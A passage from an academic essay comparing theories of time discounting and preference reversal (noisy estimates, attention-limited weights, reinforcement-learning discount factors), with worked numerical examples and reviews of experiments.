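The noisier the signal, the closer the estimate stays to the prior mean. If the error variance is proportional to the delay, σ_t² = σ_ε² · t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u². With a prior mean of zero, the agent's average estimate is u_t/(1 + αt), and an observer would take the agent for a hyperbolic discounter.

With α = 1 per day, the average estimates in the opening example equal the hyperbolic agent's values and reverse in the same way. Individual estimates vary around these averages, so choices are partly random. If σ_ε and σ_u are both 10, about 39 per cent of agents choose the reward of 16 on Monday and 58 per cent choose it on Tuesday. Gabaix and Laibson write that all agents would take the earlier reward once it was immediate, but their formula for choice probabilities implies that only a majority would.

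The paper states that these agents never want to restrict their own choices unless someone pays them to. On Monday, the agent expects to have a clearer idea of the rewards' value by Tuesday, so it prefers to decide then. Keeping both options open can't lower its expected value if it will choose between them with better information. Its earlier and later selves want the same thing and differ only in what they know. These reversals therefore don't violate time consistency, which rules out only changes of plan made without new information.

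The agent can still choose badly. Gabaix and Laibson describe drivers who lose 2 if they swerve and 4 if they hit a pothole. Most potholes are small, and the drivers see this one poorly from a distance, so on average they estimate the damage at 1.3 and stay on course. They realise how big it is when it is too late to swerve. In the opening example, the 30 is worth more than the 16, and someone who knew this could help the agent by holding it to Monday's plan, though the agent would see no reason to agree.

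Experimenters have mostly found that people have only a weak desire for commitment and are willing to pay little for it. Gabaix and Laibson count this as support for their theory, but the finding doesn't distinguish their agents from naive hyperbolic discounters, who also see no need to bind themselves. Ericson and Laibson (2018) likewise note in *Intertemporal Choice* that people can prioritise the present without wanting commitment.

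Rewards that are worse than average provide a better way to tell noisy estimates from discount weights. A weight between 0 and 1 can only shrink a reward towards zero, while a noisy estimate moves towards the prior mean, μ. If μ is 1, a reward with a utility of 0.5 looks better the further away it is. With α = 0.1, even an event with a utility of −1 has a positive estimate on average when it is more than ten periods away.

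In Gabaix and Laibson's basic model, the error depends only on the delay, so large and small rewards have the same D(t). In *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, Gershman and Bhui (2020) let the agent reduce the error through mental effort. A larger reward justifies more effort, which produces the magnitude effect. According to Wang, the resulting weight on a reward of size s at delay T is 1/(1 + T/(γs)), where γ is a positive constant. Wang's own formula becomes 1/(1 + T/(γs + 1)) with a fully patient default and logarithmic utility. If γs is 9, the two weights after ten periods are 0.47 and 0.50, and the difference almost disappears for larger rewards.

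Measuring how steeply people discount single rewards would therefore hardly distinguish these two theories, but measuring how random their choices are might. In Gershman and Bhui's theory, the effort that makes people more patient about large rewards also makes their estimates less noisy. They re-analysed two earlier data sets, ran a new experiment, and found several signs of a link between the magnitude effect and the randomness of choices. Wang's formula gives each sequence an exact value, so it predicts no such link without an added assumption about noise.

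In the theory of Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2017), the agent makes a series of decisions and acquires limited information at each step. If it changes its choice because of what it has learned, it has no more reason to object to this in advance than Gabaix and Laibson's agent does. It might still prefer a fixed plan to save the effort of gathering information again, even if it trusted its later self.

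### Does attention change how patient people are?

Wang's model draws on research into visual attention. Cues that people have learned to associate with large rewards capture their attention, and people see each item less precisely when many are crowded together. Directing people's attention to an option can also make them value it more. Wang hypothesizes that the same mechanisms operate when people think about rewards that are months away.

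The most direct support Wang cites comes from eye-tracking experiments by Fisher (2021), which found that visual attention causally influences choices between earlier and later rewards. The evidence in Kang and Fisher (2026) is correlational, so it doesn't establish whether people choose an option because they attend to it or attend to it because they already prefer it.

Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, studied the order in which people gather information. They hid the amounts and dates of two payments on a screen and revealed each item only while the participant's cursor was over it. Participants fell into two groups of similar size. Comparative searchers compared the two amounts with each other and the two dates with each other, while integrative searchers looked at the amount and date of one option before moving to the other.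 Comparative searchers were about 60 per cent more likely to choose the larger-later payment. People who spent more of their time looking at amounts were also more patient, but search order predicted choices even after the researchers controlled for this.

In a second experiment, with 207 participants, Reeck and colleagues changed the search order by adding a one-second delay after certain cursor movements. Half the conditions slowed down moves within an option and half slowed down moves between options. On a scale from −1 for purely comparative search to 1 for purely integrative search, the group steered towards comparison averaged −0.85 and the other group averaged 0.87. The comparison group made more patient choices. Only six participants could guess what the researchers had manipulated, so the others were probably not just trying to give the expected answers.

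This is good evidence that how people attend to a choice affects their patience, but it doesn't fully fit any of the theories in which people give each option a value and choose the option with the higher one. Integrative searchers might choose this way, while comparative searchers seem to weigh the difference in money against the difference in time.

Amasino, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Amount and time exert independent influences on intertemporal choice*, found that people compared amounts with amounts and delays with delays much more often than they valued each option separately. They tracked the eye movements of 117 people, and then of another 100, as they chose between smaller payments that day and larger ones up to a year later. The choices affected what participants were paid. A model based on these comparisons fitted 107 people in the first group and 99 in the second better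 than a model that values each option separately.

People who spent more time looking at amounts also gave them more weight in their choices, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 in the two groups. Amasino and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether the looking or the weighting came first. They also found almost no correlation, 0.02 and 0.07, between the weight a person gave to amounts and the weight they gave to delays, which they contrast with theories in which amount and delay compete for a fixed total of attention. Wang's theory divides its fixed total among dates, so the finding doesn't directly test that theory.

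More patient participants also decided faster. This is some evidence against the idea that patience takes mental effort, although people who clearly prefer larger payments might decide quickly for that reason alone.

Other experiments do suggest that effort matters. In studies cited by Noor and Takeoka, people became more impatient when they had to do another mental task at the same time (Deck and Jahedi) and discounted less when they imagined specific future events (Peters and Büchel). Both results fit equally well with the theory that giving weight to the future takes effort and the theory that people's estimates of future rewards are noisy. Gabaix and Laibson cite animal research in which monkeys choosing between abstract rewards on a screen acted as if they discounted by 10 per cent per second, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. This difference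 would make sense if the monkeys understood the foraging task better, but a fixed preference for earlier rewards would not explain it.

One result is a problem for all these accounts. Ebert and Prelec found that people under a high mental load became less sensitive to time, giving similar weights to all later dates. As Noor and Takeoka point out, this seems to imply that the weight on a distant reward can rise when people have less attention to spare. But in their model, a higher cost of effort lowers the weights, and in Gabaix and Laibson's, more noise lowers D(t) at every delay. In Wang's model with a patient default, a higher attention cost makes the curve for a single reward steeper. Noor and Takeoka suggest that people who are short of attention may fall back on a flat default curve, which would require a different kind of cost function.

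None of this shows that attention causes people to reverse their plans. The experiments by Reeck and by Amasino measured patience at the moment of choice. To find reversals, the researchers would have had to question the same people again when the earlier payment was due, as Halevy did.

### Extra rewards and stated zeros

Wang notes that most studies of attention and intertemporal choice offer only one reward per option. The theories differ more clearly for sequences of rewards, where one reward can affect the weight given to another.

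Scholten and Read (2014) found that adding money to an option can make it less attractive. Wang illustrates this with a person who is indifferent between £75 today and £100 in 52 weeks. If the first option also pays £3 in 52 weeks, the person becomes more likely to choose the £100. Jiang and colleagues (2017) found that the same thing happens when money is added to the later option. Adding £3 in 53 weeks to the £100 makes the person more likely to choose the £75. Economists call this a violation of dominance, because the option becomes less attractive even though it pays at least as much as before at every date.

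Noor and Takeoka's models can't produce this result. Today's £75 keeps its full weight, so a later £3 can only add to the total. In the version with a cap, the £3 may take effort away from a future £100 payment, but the agent could always have kept its original weights, so it never chooses new ones that make the sequence worth less. The focusing theory doesn't predict the effect either, since attention to the £3 doesn't reduce attention to the £75. In Gabaix and Laibson's model with a prior mean of zero, the average estimate of the £3 is positive, so it also adds value.

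Wang's model does predict this, for the same reason it can rank £100 today above £100 today plus £10 in a month. With one-year periods, u(x) = x^0.6, δ = 0.9 and λ = 70, the £3 makes the option less attractive as long as each sequence ends with at most five periods without a payment.

Magen, Dweck and Gross reported the hidden-zero effect in 2008, showing that people choose differently when an option states when they will receive nothing. Suppose people are indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. Rewording the first option as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks" makes them more willing to wait for the £120, although the payments are the same. Read, Olivola and Hardisty found in 2017 that the effect is asymmetric, since adding "£0 today" to the £120 option does not change people's choices.

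Standard discounting predicts that neither zero has an effect, and so do Noor and Takeoka's models, in which the agent spends no effort on an empty period. Wang explains the asymmetry by the length of each sequence. "£100 today" covers only the present, so mentioning a zero in 25 weeks adds empty periods that take attention from the £100. The £120 option already covers the whole period from today to week 25, so mentioning today's zero adds nothing.

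Read and colleagues attribute the effect to uneven attention to opportunity costs, meaning what a person gives up by choosing an option. Someone tempted by £100 today may not think about receiving nothing in 25 weeks until they see the zero written out, whereas someone considering the later payment is already aware of going without money today. This explanation also relies on attention, but it doesn't require a fixed stock of attention divided among dates.

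Read and Scholten's trade-off model offers another possible explanation for the violation of dominance. In this model, people weigh the total utility of a sequence against its average waiting time, with larger rewards counting for more in the average. Adding £3 in a year to £75 today raises the average wait from zero to about six and a half weeks if u(x) = x^0.6. If people dislike this wait more than they value the £3, the option becomes less attractive. Wang acknowledges that the model can explain most of the same findings, but objects that it needs many more parameters.

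Some evidence also goes against a fixed total. Noor and Takeoka cite work by Read and Scholten suggesting that adding a future reward can make people more patient about other dates. In Wang's model, an added reward always takes weight from the others, and in Noor and Takeoka's version with a cap it can never add weight to them. Noor and Takeoka suggest that thinking about one future date may make it easier to think about others, which would require a cost function that links the dates.

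An experiment could help distinguish Wang's explanation from the trade-off model by comparing three descriptions of the earlier option: £75 today, £75 today and £0 in a year, and £75 today and £3 in a year. With the settings used above, Wang's model values them at 13.3, 7.6 and 8.4. Mentioning the later date lowers the option's value, and adding £3 on that date restores only part of it. In the trade-off model, the stated zero changes neither the total utility nor the average wait, so the first two versions are equally good, while the £3 makes the third worse. The test would be less clear if people shift their attention very easily, because with λ = 2 Wang's model also ranks the £3 version slightly below the £0 version.

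## Whether attention-limited discounting reverses preferences

An agent with Wang's weights can reverse its plans in either direction. It may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one as soon as it can, or plan to take the smaller one and then decide to wait. The direction depends on how much its default discount factors reduce the value of later rewards and on where it ends the evaluation window for each option.

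### Why elapsed time matters

The argument has three premises. First, the attention weights in a window must always add up to 1, so any attention taken from one period goes to the others. Second, a period leaves the window once it has passed. In Wang's account, an agent attends to a period by imagining what it would be like to receive the reward then, and it has no reason to keep doing this once the period is over. Third, the agent revalues whatever remains using the same formula, with the same proportions between the default discount factors, and does not remember how it divided its attention before.

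These premises seem at first to guarantee time consistency. Within one sequence, the ratio between the weights on any two periods i and j is

w_i / w_j = (d_i / d_j) · exp((u(s_i) − u(s_j))/λ).

The other periods do not appear in this expression. With exponential defaults, d_i/d_j stays δ^(i−j) as time passes. When a period drops out, its attention goes to the remaining periods in proportion to what they already had. The new weights are therefore a positive multiple of the old ones, which satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

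Their theorem, however, concerns an agent that applies one list of weights to all its options, so the multiple is the same for each. In Wang's model, each option has its own stock of attention, and its multiple is 1/(1 − e), where e is the share of that stock that went to the elapsed periods. This share can differ between options, and an option with a larger share gets a larger multiple.

Example A shows how this produces a reversal. An agent with λ = 1 and a fully patient default, δ = 1, can take a reward of utility 2 or wait 16 more periods for one of utility 3. It ends each window at the reward. Each empty period adds 1 to the denominator of the weight formula, the smaller reward adds exp(2) ≈ 7.4, and the larger reward adds exp(3) ≈ 20.1.

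Ten periods before the smaller reward is due, the window for that reward contains ten empty periods. The reward gets 7.4/17.4 of the attention, or 0.42, and is worth 0.85. The larger reward has 26 empty periods before it, gets 20.1/46.1 of the attention, or 0.44, and is worth 1.31, so the agent plans to wait for it. When the smaller reward is due, it is the only thing in its window and is worth its full 2. The larger reward still has 16 empty periods before it and is worth 1.67, so the agent takes the smaller one.

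The ten elapsed periods had received 58 per cent of the attention in the smaller option's window and 22 per cent in the larger option's. When they dropped out of the windows, the smaller option's value was multiplied by 2.35 and the larger option's by 1.28. The larger option had been worth 1.54 times as much as the smaller one, but after this change the smaller option was worth more.

Preferences reverse only if the gap between the rewards is long enough. With these utilities, the agent always prefers the larger reward from far enough ahead, and it abandons that plan only if the gap is at least 11 periods. Doubling both utilities, to 4 and 6, raises this threshold to 202 periods, because the larger reward then gets nearly all the attention in its window even after a long wait. With a patient default, present bias therefore mainly affects rewards that are small relative to λ.

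### Reversals toward patience

An impatient default can produce the opposite reversal. In example B, λ is still 1, but δ is 0.5, the utilities are 4 and 5, and the larger reward comes three periods after the smaller one. The table gives the value of each option as the smaller reward approaches.

| Periods until the smaller reward | Example A: smaller | Example A: larger | Example B: smaller | Example B: larger |
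|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.31 | 0.104 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 3.60 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.62 | 3.86 | 4.16 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 4.57 |

Ten periods ahead, the agent in example B values the smaller reward more than twice as much as the larger one, but at the moment of choice it prefers to wait for the larger one. In both examples, the ranking changes between two periods and one period before the smaller reward is due.

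In example B, the periods that elapse initially receive nearly all the attention in both options' windows, because the impatient default favours early periods. The remaining periods receive 2.6 per cent for the smaller option and 1.0 per cent for the larger. Once the early periods pass, the value of the smaller reward rises by a factor of 38 and that of the larger by a factor of 102.

The general rule follows from the weight formula. Here v_s and v_l are the utilities of the smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards divided by λ, and t_s and t_l are their dates. Each option's value, also divided by λ, is a fraction with numerator d·exp(v)·v, where d is the reward's default weight and v is its utility divided by λ. The denominator is the sum of the contributions of all the periods in the window. As time passes, the ratio of the numerators stays the same, while both denominators fall by the same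 amount. The smaller denominator therefore falls by a greater proportion, so the value of that option rises relative to the other.

When the two options are equally good, the one with the smaller denominator must also have the smaller numerator. Time therefore works in favour of the smaller-sooner reward if its numerator is the smaller of the two, that is, if δ^(t_l)·exp(v_l)·v_l is greater than δ^(t_s)·exp(v_s)·v_s. Taking logarithms gives

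ln(v_l/v_s) + (v_l − v_s) > ln(1/δ) · (t_l − t_s).

This is the condition in Wang's Proposition 3 on the common-delay effect. Wang proves that, for two equally attractive options, the effect always occurs if δ is 1 and occurs exactly when the inequality holds if δ is lower. Because this agent has time invariance, the proposition also describes what happens as the rewards get closer. The agent can reverse only from the larger-later reward to the smaller-sooner one if the inequality holds, and only in the other direction if the opposite inequality holds.

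In example A the right-hand side is zero, because ln(1) is zero, and the condition holds. In example B the left-hand side is 1 + ln(1.25), about 1.22, and the right-hand side is 3·ln(2), about 2.08, so the condition fails. The condition does not depend on how far away the rewards are, so an agent can reverse its preference between a given pair of rewards at most once.

The condition also determines which reward the agent prefers when both are far away. With an impatient default, the early empty periods then make up nearly all of both denominators, so the ranking depends on the numerators. For utilities of 4 and 5 with δ = 0.5, the agent prefers the larger reward both from far away and at the moment of choice if the gap between the rewards is one period. With a gap of two to four periods, it plans to take the smaller reward but then waits for the larger one. With a longer gap, it plans to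 take the smaller reward and does so. The agent therefore never shows present bias about this pair, even though it is impatient.

People sometimes reverse in this direction too. Across four studies, *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency* (Sayman and Öncüler, 2009) found that a person may prefer the smaller-sooner reward while both are in the future, but decide to wait once the smaller one becomes available. *Non-parametric test of time consistency* (Takeuchi, 2011) also found that many participants in a laboratory experiment were biased toward the future. Both papers connect the pattern with a discount curve that falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Wang's curve has this shape when the reward is large and the default is impatient.

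These findings only weakly support Wang's explanation. With the rewards held constant, his condition fails when the gap between them is long, whereas Sayman and Öncüler saw more reversals toward waiting when the delays to and between the rewards were short, up to about a week. The two can be compatible, because the model also rules out this reversal when the gap is very long. But the range of gaps in which the reversal occurs depends on δ, λ and the unit of time, and an experiment would have to estimate all of these to test the model. Noor and Takeoka's theory also allows this reversal, although its basic form has no fixed total of attention.

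### When both windows end on the same date

In example A, the agent stops looking at the smaller option 16 periods earlier than at the larger one. If it instead valued both options over a window ending on the date of the larger reward, it would also have to attend to the 16 empty periods after the smaller reward. Ten periods ahead, the smaller option would then be worth 0.44 and the larger one 1.31, so the agent would plan to wait. At the moment of choice, they would be worth 0.63 and 1.67, so it would still wait.

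More generally, if both windows end on the same date, a choice between two single rewards can flip only from smaller-sooner to larger-later. To see why, let D be the sum of the default weights of all the periods still in the window. The period with the reward contributes d·exp(v) to the denominator instead of d, which adds an extra amount b = d·(exp(v) − 1). The value of the option, divided by λ, is then

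[v / (1 − exp(−v))] · [b / (D + b)].

The first factor depends only on the size of the reward and is greater for the larger one. If the two options are equally good, the second factor must be smaller for the larger-later reward. That reward therefore has a smaller b and a smaller denominator, D + b. As periods pass, both denominators fall by the same amount, so the larger-later reward moves ahead. The smaller-sooner reward cannot move ahead from a tie, so preference cannot switch in the other direction.

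This result holds for any positive defaults, provided their proportions stay the same as time passes. If the default is fully patient, preferences never reverse, because both rewards have the same default weight. The larger one therefore has the greater b and is worth more, however late it comes in the window. Limited attention alone does not make this agent prefer the earlier of two single rewards. The present bias in example A came from ending the two windows on different dates.

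The preference in Example B still reverses with a common end date. Ten periods ahead, the agent prefers the smaller reward, which is worth 0.104 against 0.045 for the larger. At the moment of choice it prefers the larger, which is worth 4.57 against 3.94. In Lattimore and Hutter's framework, a fixed end date keeps preferences consistent if the weights on the remaining dates keep their proportions, but here the weights still depend on which reward the agent is considering.

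Wang's remedy of adding the same number of empty periods to every sequence does not make them end on the same date, because the larger-later window still ends later. With one extra period, example A reverses as before. With two, the agent waits, but the reversal returns if the gap between the rewards is 20 periods instead of 16. Wang shows that the main conclusions of Proposition 3 still hold with one added period, though the condition for an impatient agent is slightly different.

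The hidden-zero effect suggests that people do not normally use a common end date. If they did, they would already have considered the later date, and stating the zero would not change their choice. But Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, find that the effect comes from the people whose choices best fit the trade-off model. That makes it less likely that the zero works by extending a window of attention.

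Some evidence from animals also fits windows that give little attention to what follows a reward. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* (2021) discusses an experiment by Blanchard and colleagues in which monkeys chose between a small reward soon and a large one later. In the standard task, the delays before and after the reward always totaled six seconds, so both options ended at the same time, but the monkeys chose as if the delay after the reward were shorter than it was. They did the same when the researchers set that delay independently of the choice. The paper attributes this to more precise timing before the reward, when the animal has more control over the outcome. The choices were repeated and involved delays of only a few seconds, so the result provides little evidence about how people plan over months.

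If people reverse their preferences because their attention windows end on different dates, stating that the smaller option pays zero at the later date should make them patient on the day they read it and also stop them from abandoning a plan to wait. Researchers could test this by describing the smaller option with and without the later zero, and asking the same people again when the smaller payment is due.

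The common-end-date result does not extend to options with several rewards. Suppose λ = 1 and δ = 1, and an agent can choose either a reward of utility 3 in period 40 or rewards of utility 2 in each of periods 41 to 45. It values both options over a window that ends in period 45. At period 0, the five later rewards are worth 0.95 and the single reward 0.93, so the agent plans to wait for the five. At period 40, the five are worth 1.95 and the single reward 2.40, so it takes the single reward, even though the five have more than three times as much total utility. The periods before period 40 had drawn attention away from the single reward, which receives most of the attention in its window once they have passed.

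### Spending plans and memory

Wang also tests the model on spending plans. An agent has a budget of 100 to spend over periods 0 to 4, with u(x) = x^0.6, λ = 70 and default discount factors of 0.9^t. It chooses the best plan, spends the first amount, and then plans again with what is left. All the plans end in period 4, so the agent always compares them over the same periods.

If the defaults stay constant, the agent spends slightly less than it planned. In period 0 it plans to spend 24.76 in period 1, but it spends 24.74. In period 1 it plans to spend 17.32 in period 2, but it spends 17.31. The reversal is toward patience, but it changes spending by less than 0.1%.

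This happens because extra spending in a period has two effects in Wang's model: it raises that period's utility and draws attention away from the other periods. The shift in attention raises the plan's value only if the period's utility is above the plan's weighted average. In the initial plan, the agent spends about 37, 25, 17, 12 and 9 in the five periods, and the average utility is about 6.2. After the first period, which is the best, the average for the remaining periods is about 5.3. The later periods are now closer to the average, so shifting attention to them lowers the plan's value by less, and the agent moves a little spending to them.

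The result changes if the agent remembers how it divided its attention. Wang supposes that when the agent reaches period 1, it uses the weights from its last plan as its new default discount factors. The initial plan gives period 1 about 1.13 times the weight of period 2, compared with 1.11 under the original defaults. The agent starts from this higher ratio and again shifts attention toward the larger reward, so it spends about 26.2 in period 1, around 6 per cent more than planned.

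Carrying the weights forward counts the size of each reward twice. The old weights are proportional to d·exp(u/λ), and the formula multiplies them by exp(u/λ) again. If the planned amounts did not change, the new weights would be proportional to d·exp(2u/λ), as if λ had been halved. Repeating this at every step concentrates the agent's attention more and more. Wang expects the overspending to continue until the agent reaches the last period or runs out of money.

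Proposition 8 gives the general result for the move from period 0 to period 1. It applies when λ is high enough and the utility function satisfies a technical condition, which logarithmic utility does. Any plan in which spending is positive and falls every period is the best plan at period 0 for some impatient defaults. An agent with such a plan spends less than it intended in period 1 if its defaults are constant, and more if it uses its last weights as defaults. The requirement on λ matters because an impatient agent with a low enough λ may spend everything immediately, as Wang also proves for a class of utility functions, leaving no later plan to break.

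Wang concludes that an agent needs memory of its earlier attention to behave in a present-biased way, and that an agent without memory may do the reverse. This is right for the spending problem but not for choices between single rewards. The agent in example A has no memory and is present-biased, and it would keep its plan if it carried its weights forward. For example, if it remembered a separate set of weights for each option from ten periods ahead and used them as defaults when it chose, the smaller reward would still be worth 2, since it is alone in its window, but the larger one would be worth 2.89 instead of 1.67.

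Whether memory makes an agent more or less likely to keep a plan depends on the plan, because memory strengthens attention to the periods that had large rewards. In the spending problem, the impatient defaults lead the agent to plan its largest remaining purchase for the next period, so memory strengthens attention to the near future. In example A, the large reward is the later one. Memory can increase attention only to that reward, because an immediate reward on its own already has all the attention in its window.

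Some evidence suggests that attention persists in this way. *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* (2024) describes experiments in which participants learned that one visual distractor signalled a high-value outcome and another a low-value one. The researchers then told them that both outcomes had the same value, low in one experiment and high in another. Participants still looked more at the distractor that had signalled the better outcome, even when they received feedback on every trial. These experiments concern eye movements toward familiar cues, while Wang's explanation requires attention to persist for a future date.

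The spiking network gives another reason to consider memory, because its connection strengths at the end of one evaluation would be the starting strengths for the next unless something reset them. More learning steps correspond to a lower λ, so continuing to learn about the same rewards would concentrate attention, just as the carried-forward weights do. The defaults would stay constant only if the network returned to its original strengths before each new decision.

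### Keeping elapsed periods in the window

The reversals in examples A and B depend on dropping periods that have passed, so an agent could avoid them by keeping those periods in the window. In example A, the denominators would then stay at 17.4 and 46.1. The options would still be worth 0.85 and 1.31 when the smaller reward became available, and the agent would wait as planned. In general, the values change only if the window, the defaults or the rewards change.

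This objection is mathematically correct, but it describes an agent whose choices depend on when its window began. Suppose two such agents can each have a utility of 2 now or 3 in 16 periods. One has just received the offer and takes the 2. The other received it ten periods ago and waits for the 3, although both now face the same rewards and delays. The second agent has gained time consistency by giving up time invariance, just as the hyperbolic agent does when it fixes its discount curve to the calendar.

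Starting a separate window for each offer also leads to strange comparisons between old and new offers. An agent that has waited ten periods for a reward of utility 2 values it at 0.85 when it arrives. If someone then offers it an immediate reward of utility 1 instead, the agent values that at 1 because no periods have elapsed in the new offer's window. The agent would give up the better reward because it had known about it for longer. After a wait of 100 periods, it would value the reward of utility 2 at only 0.14 on arrival.

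Using the same starting date for every option avoids this problem. But in every decision, the agent then has to attend to an ever longer past in which it can no longer receive anything. That is hard to reconcile with Wang's interpretation of attention as imagining future rewards, and with the idea that attention is scarce.

An agent might instead keep only the recent past. Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, propose that animals maximise their rate of reward over a window of this kind. It covers a fixed length of past time, T_ime, and the delay until the next reward. The past is there because animals use it to estimate what they could earn elsewhere, and its length is finite because they cannot store and process their whole history. If the past reward rate is zero, a reward r at delay t is worth

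r / (1 + t/T_ime).

This is a hyperbolic discount function, and a longer past makes it flatter. When T_ime is one day, it is the 1/(1+t) curve from the opening example. When T_ime is ten days, Wednesday's 30 is worth 27.3 on Tuesday, so the agent waits. Other pairs of rewards still produce reversals.

Adding a fixed stretch of past time to Wang's windows has the same effect. If the agent in example A always includes the last ten periods, it breaks its plan to wait only when the gap between the rewards is more than 40 periods, instead of more than ten. The window still moves forward with the agent, so each new decision depends on a partly different set of periods. Keeping part of the past makes reversals rarer, but the agent must keep every period since a fixed starting date to rule them out.

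## How reinforcement-learning agents discount, and when learning the discount makes them inconsistent

Most reinforcement-learning agents discount exponentially, so they keep their plans. Researchers have also tried other rules. An agent that multiplies by a discount factor at each step keeps its plans even if the factor varies, but one that weights each reward by its delay from the present can reverse them. Training can also change what an agent prefers by adjusting its discount factor.

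### Factors applied at each step

Most agents learn the value V of each state from the Bellman equation, the step-by-step shortcut for exponential discounting,

V(s) = r + γ · V(s′),

where r is the next reward and s′ is the state that follows.

The discount factor can also vary from state to state. A reward that the agent reaches through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ then has weight γ(s₀) · γ(s₁) · γ(s₂). Once the agent is in s₁, γ(s₀) drops out of the weight of every remaining reward. This divides all the weights by the same number, so the plan that was best before is still best, as in Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

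In the opening example, suppose the factor is 1/2 on Monday and 2/3 on Tuesday. On Monday, the rewards on Tuesday and Wednesday have weights of 1/2 and 1/3, as they do for the hyperbolic agent, and the agent plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 30 has a weight of 2/3 and is worth 20, so the agent still waits. The hyperbolic agent takes the 16 because it applies the factor of 1/2 again.

Even a sudden drop in patience doesn't cause a preference reversal if the value function already accounts for it. An agent might have a discount factor of 0.9 on Monday but only 0.5 on Tuesday, because it discounts heavily whenever an immediate reward is available. On Monday it values the reward of 16 on Tuesday at 14.4 and the reward of 30 on Wednesday at 13.5, so it plans to take the 16, and does so on Tuesday. An observer who assumed a factor of 0.9 on both days would have expected the agent to wait,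 and might mistake its choice for a lapse.

With factors of this kind, the same date can have different weights under two plans, because the plans pass through different states before that date. This also happens in Wang's model, where it helps cause reversals. It doesn't cause reversals here, because all the plans still open to an agent in a given state share the same past.

Martha White proposed in 2017 that designers specify tasks with a factor that depends on the transition from one state to the next. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theoretical reason for allowing something similar. An agent about to take an action can rank the policies it might follow afterwards. Pitis requires it to rank them the same way just after acting, before it sees the next state. The agent also satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so two value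 scales that produce the same ranking can differ only by a constant and a positive multiple. This gives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the later policy and E is the average over possible next states. The constant R is the reward for the action, and the multiple Γ is its discount factor.

The argument allows Γ to differ between actions. Γ can even exceed 1 for some of them, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. The agent is consistent because Γ does not depend on Π, so it applies the same factor to every policy it could follow after the action.

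Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, separate two properties of exponential discounting. Let D(s,t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. The weights are multiplicative if D(s,t) = D(s,u) · D(u,t) for every time u between s and t, which lets the agent discount step by step. They are time-homogeneous if they depend only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, only exponential weights have both properties, which matches Strotz's result. Discount factors that vary with the date give weights that are multiplicative but not time-homogeneous, so the best action can depend on the date. Hyperbolic weights depend only on the delay from now, so they are time-homogeneous, but they are not multiplicative.

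### Retuning the factor during training

The discount factor γ also affects how well an agent learns. A low factor often speeds up early learning, because the agent relies less on its poor estimates of distant rewards, but it can leave the agent too short-sighted later. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes an algorithm that adjusts γ during training. The algorithm updates the agent's network on one batch of experience using the current γ, then evaluates the updated network on the next batch using a fixed reference factor. It calculates how a small change in γ would have affected that result, and moves γ in the direction that would have improved it. On 57 Atari games, the method achieved the best results reported at the time.

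Retuning γ can change the agent's choice in the opening example. With γ = 0.5 on Monday, the agent values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 7.5, so it plans to take the 16. If an overnight update raises γ to 0.6, the agent values the 30 at 18 on Tuesday, more than the 16, so it waits.

The change in discount factor caused this apparent reversal, not the passage of time. If Monday's network were restored on Tuesday, it would take the 16 as planned, and if Tuesday's network had been in use on Monday, it would have planned to wait. Each network is an exponential discounter that keeps its own plans. If the two count as a single agent, that agent fails Lattimore and Hutter's test, because the weights 0.5^t and 0.6^t are not proportional. An agent whose settings are frozen before deployment does not change its plans in this way, but one that keeps learning during deployment can abandon a plan after any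 update. It also cannot foresee this, because its values are calculated as if the current discount factor will last.

Xu and colleagues also point out that if γ rises quickly, the value function may still estimate the old, short-sighted returns. They therefore give the network γ as an extra input, so that it learns values for many discount factors at once. The values then keep up with γ, so the agent's preferences can shift as soon as γ does.

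A learned discount factor does not have to reflect a preference about time. In one illustration, a process alternates between steps with a small, reliable reward and steps with a large, random reward that averages zero. The algorithm learned high discount factors for the reliable steps and low ones for the noisy steps, because cutting off the return at the noisy steps made the predictions more accurate.

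Learning the factor can go wrong for similar reasons. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, train a small network to choose a factor between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. The obvious way to train it is to reduce the agent's prediction error, the gap between V(s) and r + γ(s) · V(s′). But the network can reduce this error just by lowering the factor, which makes the target depend less on the uncertain V(s′), without learning anything useful about the task. In one version, the average factor fell to 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments for which they report it, although nothing in the task called for such short-sightedness.

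They avoided this by training the factor to match multi-step returns calculated with a separate reference factor. With this change, one standard algorithm's average score on a simulated walking task rose from about 5,370 to 6,910. Their proof that the values converge covers only a fixed set of factors. Once training ends, the agent discounts step by step in the ordinary way and keeps its plans, but until then its preferences can change as the factors do.

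Researchers now also use Xu and colleagues' method to adjust settings other than the discount factor. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a coefficient in the loss that trains the policy. Adjusting this coefficient changes how the agent learns, but does not directly change how it weighs later rewards.

### Building hyperbolic weights from exponential ones

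Hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit the Bellman equation, because no single factor links the value of one state to the value of the next. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues worked around this in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) by combining many exponentially discounted values.

They start from a result Peter Sozou published in 1998. If a reward faces a constant risk λ per unit of time of disappearing, its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). This is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). An agent that does not know λ has to average over the possible values of λ. If its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is 1/(1+kt), which is the hyperbolic discount function.

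The same average can be written in terms of γ:

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) · γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1).

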